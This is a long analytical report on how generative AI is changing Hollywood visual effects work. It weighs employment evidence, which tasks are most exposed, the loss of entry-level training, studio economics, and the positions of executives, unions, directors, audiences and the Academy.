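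The researchers therefore looked at which occupations had shrunk. They used three published measures of exposure to AI, and on each one the most exposed quarter of creative jobs had grown faster than employment in the rest of the state's economy. This is good evidence against a general collapse of creative work, but weaker evidence about visual effects jobs, because the exposed group also includes software developers and writers. One measure is based on what language models can do, and the other two date from 2021 and 2023, before video models were much use to a studio, so a compositor's job could look safer on these measures than it is. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, describes a study that found little sign of a broad fall in artists' earnings, but this too is weaker evidence about visual effects jobs.

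Otis College also interviewed more than 20 creative workers in late 2025 and early 2026. It concluded that AI was replacing tasks rather than workers, and that no interviewee had described the loss of an entire role. Yet one video editor recalled being told "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore" and being pointed to AI tools instead, which sounds very much like the loss of a role. Another editor hid their AI use because they feared seeming expendable. If that is common, surveys will underestimate how much work the tools already do. Otis College (2026) lists Sony Pictures among the supporters of its research, though the employment figures come from public records.

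Narayan and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners in the first half of 2025, all with blockbuster credits and some experience of AI. A junior artist told them, "I'm still just doing roto", although managers quoted in the press at the time said that software was taking over rotoscoping. Senior artists benefited more, because they could use AI to test an approach before assigning people to it. AI images sometimes created extra work, because artists had to rebuild them properly after the client approved the idea. None of the 15 gave AI as a reason to leave the industry, but people who had already left were less likely to be in the sample.

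CVL Economics, a research firm, had predicted faster change. The Animation Guild and other artists' groups commissioned its January 2024 survey of 300 entertainment executives and managers. Three-quarters said generative AI had already helped their divisions to eliminate, reduce or combine jobs. CVL estimated that generative AI would affect about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. Production employment fell by 45,000 between January 2024 and February 2026, but this doesn't confirm the forecast, because the fall had other causes and a job can be "affected" without disappearing. In visual effects, junior artists were still tracing outlines by hand in 2025, which suggests that the executives expected too much change too quickly.

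### Which tasks are most exposed

Rotoscoping and clean-up jobs are the most exposed to AI because anyone can check the result; in Otis College's words, "the wire is gone or it isn't". One artist told Narayan and colleagues that AI could get a rotoscoping job about 75 per cent of the way, leaving a skilled person to refine the rest. According to an analysis by the consulting firm Roland Berger, cited by Seale, vendors were building AI into labour-intensive tasks that had once occupied large teams of juniors for months. Much of this work is done in India, so the first large job losses could occur there and be missing from Californian statistics.

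Matte painters create backgrounds such as a distant city or mountain range. Video models are good at generating plausible scenery, and a background often only has to match the camera and lighting. eWeek's *AI Film Studios Are Challenging Hollywood's Traditional Production Model* (2026) describes how the AI studio Promise generated a meadow around an actor in real time while filming the horror film *Touch Grass*. A production that works this way may not need a matte painter for that shot, or an artist to cut the actor out of the original background. A recurring location is harder to automate because it has to stay consistent from every angle.

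Junior compositors do both routine and skilled work. Software can increasingly key a green screen or produce a first version of a simple shot, but someone still has to match the grain, fix the edges and respond to the director. Another practitioner in Narayan and colleagues' study said half the job was interpreting notes such as "Make it cooler but warmer".

AI can also create compositing work. The owner of an effects company told Otis College about a high-profile television production where 15 artists were "sitting at workstations fixing the AI", and their wages cancelled out the savings. This is one anecdote about someone else's production, and the owner had a business reason to doubt the tools. Still, it suggests that work repairing generated footage will grow, at least until the models need less repair.

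Training the models also provides work, though perhaps only temporarily. From late 2025, recruiters approached Canadian and American effects artists about short contracts at Meta, according to Seale. A similar advertisement was for work assessing AI-generated images and helping to improve a model's output. Sam Cole, an artist in Toronto who ignored the approaches, said, "They're recruiting us to put ourselves out of business". An artist who took a contract was less worried and compared the project to advanced social media filters.

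Executives expect to keep experienced artists for now. *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference* (Lang, 2026) reports that Shawn Walsh of the vendor Cinesite told a panel in October 2026 that artists would be needed "for the foreseeable future" to manage the transition. That is some reassurance to supervisors and senior compositors, but less to people looking for their first job.

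### Where the next supervisors would come from

Many effects artists start in rotoscoping or paint. The work is dull, but it teaches them how edges blur when an actor moves and how a shot passes between departments, and they sit near people who can explain their mistakes. If software does the routine part, a vendor can save a junior's wages immediately, but in perhaps ten years there will be fewer experienced artists to hire. Each vendor also has an incentive to leave training to its competitors, because artists change employers so often.

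Otis College found concern about entry-level roles but said they weren't yet shrinking at scale. In Quebec the damage is already visible, though mainly for reasons other than generative AI. BCTQ reports that enrolment in college programmes in digital creation and animation has fallen by more than 25 per cent, and that fewer than 30 per cent of graduates find work in their field. Students seem to be responding to the shortage of jobs, so even if work returned, the province would have fewer trained people to do it.

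Vendors could replace the old apprenticeship with a deliberate one, in which juniors correct AI mattes under supervision and still do some shots by hand. That costs money, and vendors on fixed bids have little to spare. Most of their artists are also not entitled to the retraining in IATSE's contracts.

### Whether cheaper shots create enough new work

Supporters of AI often argue that lower prices will lead studios to order more effects. Christopher Nichols of the software company Chaos, quoted by Narayan and colleagues, expects "fewer artists per project but more projects in general". Bryn Mooser, co-founder of the AI studio Asteria, argues that smaller, cheaper teams could help reverse the decline in Los Angeles, eWeek reports.

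The claim depends on how quickly demand grows compared with the labour saved. Suppose studios order 1,000 shots a year from a group of vendors at $10,000 each. Each shot takes ten days of an artist's time at $700 a day, so labour costs $7,000, and everything else costs $3,000. AI then cuts the labour to six days, or $4,200, and adds $300 in software and computing. If competition forces the vendors to pass the whole saving to the studios, the price falls to $7,500.

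With the same $10 million, the studios can now order 1,333 shots, which take 8,000 days of work instead of 10,000. One job in five disappears even though the studios spend all their savings on more shots, because only 56 cents of each dollar spent on effects now goes to wages, down from 70. To keep everyone employed, the studios would have to order 1,667 shots, which would raise their spending by a quarter to $12.5 million.

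Individual productions can increase their orders by that much, as *House of David* did with AI shots in its second season. It is harder for a whole company. Netflix's content budget could grow by up to 17 per cent in 2026, but that money also pays for actors, sport and everything else on the service. The required increase also rises steeply as AI saves more labour. A 90 per cent cut in labour per shot would require ten times as many shots to keep the same amount of work.

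Shots that a production would otherwise have cut, such as the collapse in *El Eternauta*, add work without replacing any. So do films that are made only because they have become affordable. George Strompolos, who runs Promise, estimates that films combining actors with AI could cost 20 to 50 per cent less than conventional ones, and each additional film would employ a crew as well as effects artists. But the new work may not go to the people who lost their jobs, because it may be in a different country or require different skills.

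## Who supports the change and who opposes it

Opinion on AI in Hollywood is only partly split between keen executives and hostile crews, although entertainment journalists often describe it that way. The A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies*, for instance, calls the technology "particularly well loved by the suits". But studios are also suing AI companies, some effects artists run generative models on their own computers, and the main crew union wants a say in how employers use AI, not a ban. People's views often depend on what they have to sell. A film star can charge for a digital copy of their face, but the software is supposed to reduce the working time that a compositor sells.

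### What executives say, and to whom

Ted Sarandos of Netflix argues that AI will help artists rather than replace them. "It takes great artists to make something great," he said in July 2026, as The Economist reported. He also expects Netflix to spend its savings on more programmes, which would benefit viewers.

Sarandos has given many of his figures to investors. The halved cost of the footage in *The American Experiment*, the comparison of *Pedro Páramo* with *The Irishman* and the count of 300 titles all came from earnings calls or a letter to shareholders. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so Netflix presumably has some basis for these numbers. But executives also use these calls and letters to show that the business is well run, so Sarandos has little reason to mention a shot that took longer with AI than it would have without.

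Albert Cheng of Amazon MGM Studios spoke to Axios a month after SAG-AFTRA began negotiating with the studios, with AI as one of the main subjects. Cheng called "human-centered" AI a "North Star" and described a "creator in the loop" approach, in which people still make the decisions. He promised to keep using human writers, actors, directors and "heads of departments, among others". That appears to include effects supervisors, but it is unclear whether it includes junior compositors.

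Not every executive is keen. Guy Danella, who runs the film division of the independent company XYZ Films, was pitched a 90-minute film made entirely with AI for a couple of million dollars. He called it "Skynet cinema", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, "because it feels like we're coming for the humans", Malay Mail (2025) reported. Studios on the whole have been slow to adopt AI and restrictive about its use because of copyright worries and union talks, according to *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026), an article from the entertainment data company Luminate. Small AI studios and independents have moved fastest, followed by Netflix and Amazon. Netflix and Amazon also talk about AI more than the other big studios, which may make executives as a group look more enthusiastic than they are.

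### The objections of artists and crew

Crew members have reason to think that the savings from AI will come out of their pay. The producer Ryan Kavanaugh said AI had cut the budget of Doug Liman's film about the disputed inventor of Bitcoin from an estimated $200 million to $70 million, according to Фильм Про. Below-the-line costs, which include crew, equipment and locations, fell from $130 million to $35 million. That drop would account for nearly three-quarters of the total savings. Kavanaugh's company supplied the technology, and the $200 million is only an estimate of what the film would have cost without it. Still, he offered the figures as a selling point, and the company has since met with studios that wanted to know how it had saved so much. TheWrap's *Doug Liman's AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood* describes the reaction to its report from the set as "outrage, fear and skepticism".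 At about the same time, 1,000 Disney employees lost their jobs.

For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Ninety-nine per cent disliked generative AI, and 85 per cent never used it in their work. Three-quarters thought it had made their jobs or client base less secure, and 54 per cent thought it had reduced their income. The sample included illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists. The researchers found most participants through social media, and they acknowledge that a survey advertised as being about AI's effect on the workplace may have attracted people with strong, negative views. The 99 per cent figure therefore can't be applied to effects artists.

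In the same survey, about a third of the artists said their bosses or clients encouraged AI, a third said they discouraged it, and a third reported neither. Encouragement was more common in formal jobs. Freelancers often had clients who didn't want AI because of concerns about copyright, quality or reputation. One art director said that "only the CEO and staff immediately beneath him" seemed to like it, which closely matches the journalists' description. But many other respondents worked for people who shared their doubts.

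Effects artists seem more open to the tools. Those interviewed by Narayan and colleagues compared generative software to programs they already knew, such as Nuke, and one of them, Remy (a pseudonym), was experimenting with open-source models on local computers. Interviewees were all expected to have used AI in some way, so the study probably missed artists who refuse to use it. The interviewees' objections were often practical. Ellis, another interviewee, tested a face-replacement model and got "a different version of the character's face" from shot to shot. She also complained that generative tools "bake everything together".

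Consent matters to artists because their past work may have helped to train the software that competes with them. Animation Magazine, summarising a Luminate report on animation, says that artists regard such training as "a kind of labor theft", and that concept artists, who have already lost work to image generators, are especially opposed. Visual effects artists interviewed by Narayan and colleagues preferred to keep their work out of public models. Some liked tools such as CopyCat, which artists train on their own material.

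Credit is a related problem, because good effects work hides the labour that went into it. Narayan and colleagues argue that publicity about AI hides that labour further. An executive who praises AI for a shot of a collapsing building may not mention the people who prepared the plate and repaired the result. In the same study, an official of a Belgian animation workers' union objected that AI uses too much electricity and water. One effects artist disagreed, and thought AI might save energy in an industry that already uses a great deal.

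### What the unions want

In its 2023 principles on AI, IATSE accepted the technology as a tool for its members as long as they didn't lose jobs because of it, according to Duke University. That condition is hard to enforce because an employer can introduce a tool one year and hire fewer people the next without linking the two.

On 26 October 2026 the union appointed Jillian Arnold as its first Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer. Arnold, a video engineer, led its AI subcommittee during the 2024 contract negotiations and was president of the local for production sound and video workers. IATSE (2026) quotes her as saying that technology can expand what workers achieve, but that they need "a meaningful voice" in how companies develop and introduce it. John Lewis, who directs the union's Canadian affairs, said that employers may use an AI system in one country but not the other. One person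 following both countries could help the union notice this before its main contract expires in 2027.

Arnold's first large project is a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The partners announced on 4 December 2026 that they would study AI's effects on jobs, working conditions and privacy, and develop practical responses. Ziyaad Bhorat of Mozilla said that most of the technology industry's efforts to win over Hollywood had "focused on studios and marquee talent", and that the real change happens below the line. The announcement (IATSE, 2026) mentions "worker-centric technologies" but gives no budget or timetable. If the partnership collects reliable information from members about which tasks AI is taking over, the union could use it in the 2027 negotiations. Most effects artists aren't members, however, so including them would take a special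 effort.

The Writers Guild ended its long-standing sponsorship of the Urbanworld film festival after the festival decided to accept films made with AI, Фильм Про reported. The guild had already agreed to terms with the studios that allow AI on their productions, so it seems to object more strongly to honouring such films than to working under rules that permit them.

Leading actors can be more flexible. Alexandra Shannon of Creative Artists Agency, which represents many stars, told The Economist that a number of its clients had worried in 2023 about companies exploiting their faces and voices, but are now excited about AI if they get "consent, controls and compensation". In June 2026 the Human Consent Foundation, co-founded by Cate Blanchett, opened a database where people can record how AI systems may use their likeness. Compositors can sign up too, but few companies want to license their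 likenesses. According to an article on the website of the law firm Perkins Coie, automation would fall mostly on post-production because the protections for actors, writers and directors didn't extend to other crew.

### Directors on both sides

Christopher Nolan has compared AI to the Trojan Horse, telling an interviewer, "Everyone knows the Greeks are inside it" (Dunn, 2026, *Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies*). He was encouraged that people his children's age dismiss AI videos as "slop". Nolan avoids computer effects where he can, so he would save less from cheaper ones than most blockbuster makers would. Kane Parsons, who directed the hit *Backrooms* for A24, told an interviewer that he would make AI "disappear" if he could. A24 accepted Google's investment in AI film tools in June 2026.

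George Lucas, the creator of *Star Wars*, thinks opposition is pointless. "There's nothing you can do about it," he said, comparing critics to people who objected to cars because they were more dangerous than horses and carts. His prediction doesn't answer the labour objection, since cars did put cart drivers out of work.

Jon Erwin, who is more positive, told The Economist that high costs push Hollywood towards endless sequels, and that AI could make riskier ideas affordable. At a conference he showed footage from his series *The Old Stories: Moses*, starring Ben Kingsley, and the audience gasped when he said "We prepped it in three weeks, and shot it in a week", according to TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*. Erwin runs a company that specialises in such productions, so he gains from persuading others to try them. A one-week shoot may let a producer make a series that no studio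 would otherwise fund, but it gives the crew only one week of filming work.

Steven Soderbergh used nearly ten minutes of generated images in a documentary about John Lennon and thought they improved it. He argued that people would have reacted very differently if the same footage had taken two years and $2.5 million to make with traditional effects. He is probably right, and his argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI pictures are bad by definition. But someone worried about jobs could answer that the $2.5 million would have paid effects artists.

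Many directors hold a position between these. Steven Spielberg told an audience at the South by Southwest festival that he opposed AI "if it replaces a creative individual" but saw its value in many disciplines. Zack Snyder wants a person to compose every shot and real people to appear in it, but he seemed relaxed about software removing a plant from the background in a Variety interview quoted in *Zack Snyder Shares Refreshingly Candid Take On AI in Hollywood* (Redmond, 2026). Directors with this view would resist a synthetic actor but might welcome a lot of AI in visual effects, where they may never meet the people whose jobs are at risk.

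Planning tools can also divide directors from crew. Martin Scorsese became an adviser to the AI company Black Forest Labs in June 2026 and appeared in a promotional video suggesting that film-makers use its FLUX model for storyboards, the drawings that plan a scene shot by shot. The Art Directors Guild accused him of betraying artists, because its members draw storyboards for a living, according to CNN Chile's *El Sindicato de Directores de Arte acusa a Scorsese* (2026). A director may think of storyboards as private notes because the audience never sees them.

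### Kathleen Kennedy's framework

Some of the disagreement arises because "AI" can mean anything from a tool that erases wires to an invented actor. The *Star Wars* producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, a dean at the American Film Institute, have held private meetings on the subject since November 2023. *First Look* (Rushfield, 2026), an article by a journalist who attended, describes a changing group of Oscar-winning film-makers, actors, studio executives and technologists. After a larger meeting of 120 people in August 2026, the group published its first proposal, asking Hollywood to stop treating all AI as one thing.

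In the framework, "Human Generative Workflows" are uses in which people keep detailed creative control of what the software generates. Work by Erwin's or Eyeline's artists might qualify if they choose the inputs, direct the changes and finish the picture by hand. The group wants to distinguish such uses from machine-generated performances that replace actors.

A shared vocabulary would help studios disclose what they do and unions say what they object to. It wouldn't settle the dispute over jobs, because control and employment are separate matters. If one artist uses a video model to make a stadium crowd that used to take ten artists, and can adjust every section of the stand, that artist has full creative control but the other nine need new work. Rushfield couldn't name the participants because the meetings were off the record, but the groups he lists don't include effects artists or other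 crew. Bhorat's complaint four months later about the attention given to studios and stars could apply to these meetings too.

### From *El Eternauta* to *Punky Duck*

Discussing generative AI remained risky in Hollywood after Netflix acknowledged in July 2025 that it had used the technology on *El Eternauta*. In TheWrap's later article *AI Is Still a Dirty Word in Hollywood. That’s the Problem*, an executive at an AI start-up said that a few famous actors were already working on AI projects but kept quiet for fear of a backlash. The article named neither the actors nor, at the executive's request, the start-up. Netflix kept using generative AI and disclosed much wider use a year later.

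In September 2025, SAG-AFTRA and prominent actors condemned Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer whose creators were looking for a talent agent to represent it. State of AI called this the strongest backlash to an AI film project up to then, although Norwood had not appeared in a film. Actors are famous and have a strong union, and an invented actress is an obvious competitor. Compositors who lose work to a video model have no such visible competitor and usually no union to complain on their behalf, so public anger is a poor measure of which jobs are most at risk.

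Amazon got a worse reception in May 2026, when it announced three animated series made with generative tools. One was *Punky Duck*, by Jorge Gutierrez, whose earlier films and series had a handmade look and a loyal following among artists. Gutierrez first argued that artists should help to shape the technology. Lang reported in Cartoon Brew that critics saw his involvement as endorsing tools that threaten animators' jobs and exploit their work. Kotaku reported that the director Guillermo del Toro also posted indirect criticism on social media over the course of a day.

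On 28 May Gutierrez wrote that he would report death threats and asked people to leave his wife and son alone, according to Bleeding Cool (2026). The next day he left the programme. "My sincerest apology to those I upset," he wrote. He didn't say why he left, so it isn't certain that the threats drove him out. Other artists' disapproval may have mattered as much, since his reputation depended on them. Jacopo Reale, an Italian director, also received several threats after his first AI-assisted film spread online, according to *Filmmakers tout AI's use in Hollywood at the other film festival* (Angelo, 2026).

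### Don't ask, don't tell

After cases like these, film-makers who use AI have a reason to hide it. In *'Don't ask, don't tell'* (2025), a Business Insider article, one producer spoke of "a quick and short road to getting blackballed". Another said producers already struggle to prove that they add value, and that relying on AI would weaken their case. Illustrators face the same pressure from colleagues. One told Jiang et al. that art directors "will blacklist immediately" anyone they catch using AI. Some illustrators who don't use AI now record themselves working so they can answer false accusations.

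Vendors may have a financial motive too. Snyder imagined asking for a digital lamp on a table, which the effects company might build the old way or generate for very little. "Maybe they charge me the same! I don't know," he said. On a fixed bid, the vendor would keep the difference. Snyder had no evidence that this had happened, but thought it must be happening "because of the economics". Disclosure rules such as Netflix's give vendors a reason to be honest, though clients still can't check how every digital object was made.

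Several people say that Hollywood commonly conceals its use of AI. Mike Bennion, a British AI film-maker, told Angelo that a Hollywood production short of money had recently asked him to fill the gap with AI, and that he was "sworn to secrecy" about its title. Yoland Yan, whose company ComfyUI makes software for managing AI tools, said in an article excerpted by Slashdot that plenty of studios were hiring for AI without talking about it in public. Landymore's *Hollywood Is Lying to Everyone About How Much AI They’re Using* quotes Janice Min, who runs the trade publisher Ankler Media, as saying "Everyone's lying just a little bit". Bennion and Yan both benefit if AI looks normal and widespread. The three accounts are good reason to think that Hollywood uses more AI than it discloses, but they don't establish how much more.

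Secrecy also affects which results become public. A studio that halves the cost of a battle scene may tell its shareholders, while one that pays 15 artists to repair a generated scene will probably keep quiet. The published savings are therefore likely to be larger than average. Viewers get the opposite impression, because they mostly notice AI when it goes wrong. If ten of a series' 200 generated shots look strange, those ten may be the only ones that viewers recognise as AI.

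Secrecy about the use of AI also makes its effect on jobs harder to study. A producer who generates a background with AI is unlikely to disclose that the budget once included a matte painter, which makes it harder to tell whether AI or a shortage of productions caused a particular job loss. Secrecy also weakens the unions' position, because workers can't ask for a consultation about a tool that nobody has admitted using.

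### What audiences accept

Luminate asked American consumers how comfortable they were with AI in different parts of film and television production, on a five-point scale. The share who were comfortable exceeded the share who were uncomfortable by 10 percentage points for special or visual effects, 11 for sound effects, 7 for animation and 2 for dubbing. For most other uses, more people were uncomfortable than comfortable. Respondents were most uncomfortable with digital replicas or synthetic performers replacing actors.

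About a third of respondents were indifferent in every case. A score of +10 for effects therefore means roughly 38 per cent were comfortable and 28 per cent uncomfortable, which is acceptance without much enthusiasm. Luminate's article doesn't give the number of people surveyed, so the margin of error can't be calculated. The question also grouped physical special effects with visual effects. Someone who pictured software erasing a wire might have answered differently about a wholly generated battle, or about a tool that had put an artist out of work.

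A separate Luminate report on animation shows a similar pattern. Forty-six per cent of film and television consumers were uncomfortable with AI copying living or dead actors, but only 30 per cent were uncomfortable with its use for illustrations in animation, according to Advanced Television's *30% of consumers uncomfortable with GenAI in animation*. AI scriptwriting was less popular, with more people uninterested than interested in watching the results. Interest fell in every generation between May and November 2025. Older viewers were the most negative, which doesn't quite fit Nolan's description of young people as sceptical, although interest fell most sharply in generations Alpha, Z and X.

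Angelo reports that Gallup found more general hostility, with 55 per cent of Americans saying that AI makes any creative work worse than one made only by people. This doesn't necessarily contradict Luminate's result for effects, because a viewer can believe that AI makes worse art and still not care how a production removed a lamp post. The two polls suggest that a studio would get a better reception by describing a specific repair than by announcing that it made a film "with AI".

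There is much less evidence from what people watch. Viewers complained about the battles in *Young Washington*, but complaints don't show how many people stayed away. Amazon used far more AI images in the second season of *House of David*, so it evidently didn't think those in the first had done serious harm. Neither case separates the effect of AI from everything else that draws people to a film or series.

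### What the Academy allows

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, takes much the same position as the public. For films released in 2026, its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) restrict the acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and the writing awards to screenplays by human authors. Tilly Norwood therefore can't win for acting, as NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) points out. Eligibility is less clear for a forthcoming film with an AI-generated performance by Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. The Academy's chief executive, Bill Kramer, declined to say whether it would be eligible and promised to judge such questions "on a case-by-case basis", Euronews (2026) reported.

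The Academy announced no similar restriction for visual effects. Its general position, quoted in TheWrap's *Hollywood Needs AI*, has been that generative tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. Critics say this rewards filmmakers who keep quiet about using AI. The Ankler's *The Oscars' AI Lie* argues that the industry accepts AI as long as the film is prestigious enough. *The Brutalist* is the usual example. Its makers used AI to adjust Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's accents, which caused an uproar during the awards campaign, but the film still won three Oscars in 2025, including Best Actor for Brody.

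The Academy can now ask film-makers for more information about how they used AI and what people contributed. It also requires members to watch three-minute before-and-after reels from the shortlisted films before voting in the final round for visual effects. Voters can compare the original footage with the finished picture, but a film's team could show both without explaining which parts an artist built and which a model generated. The first visual effects presentations under these rules will take place between 8 and 10 January 2027.
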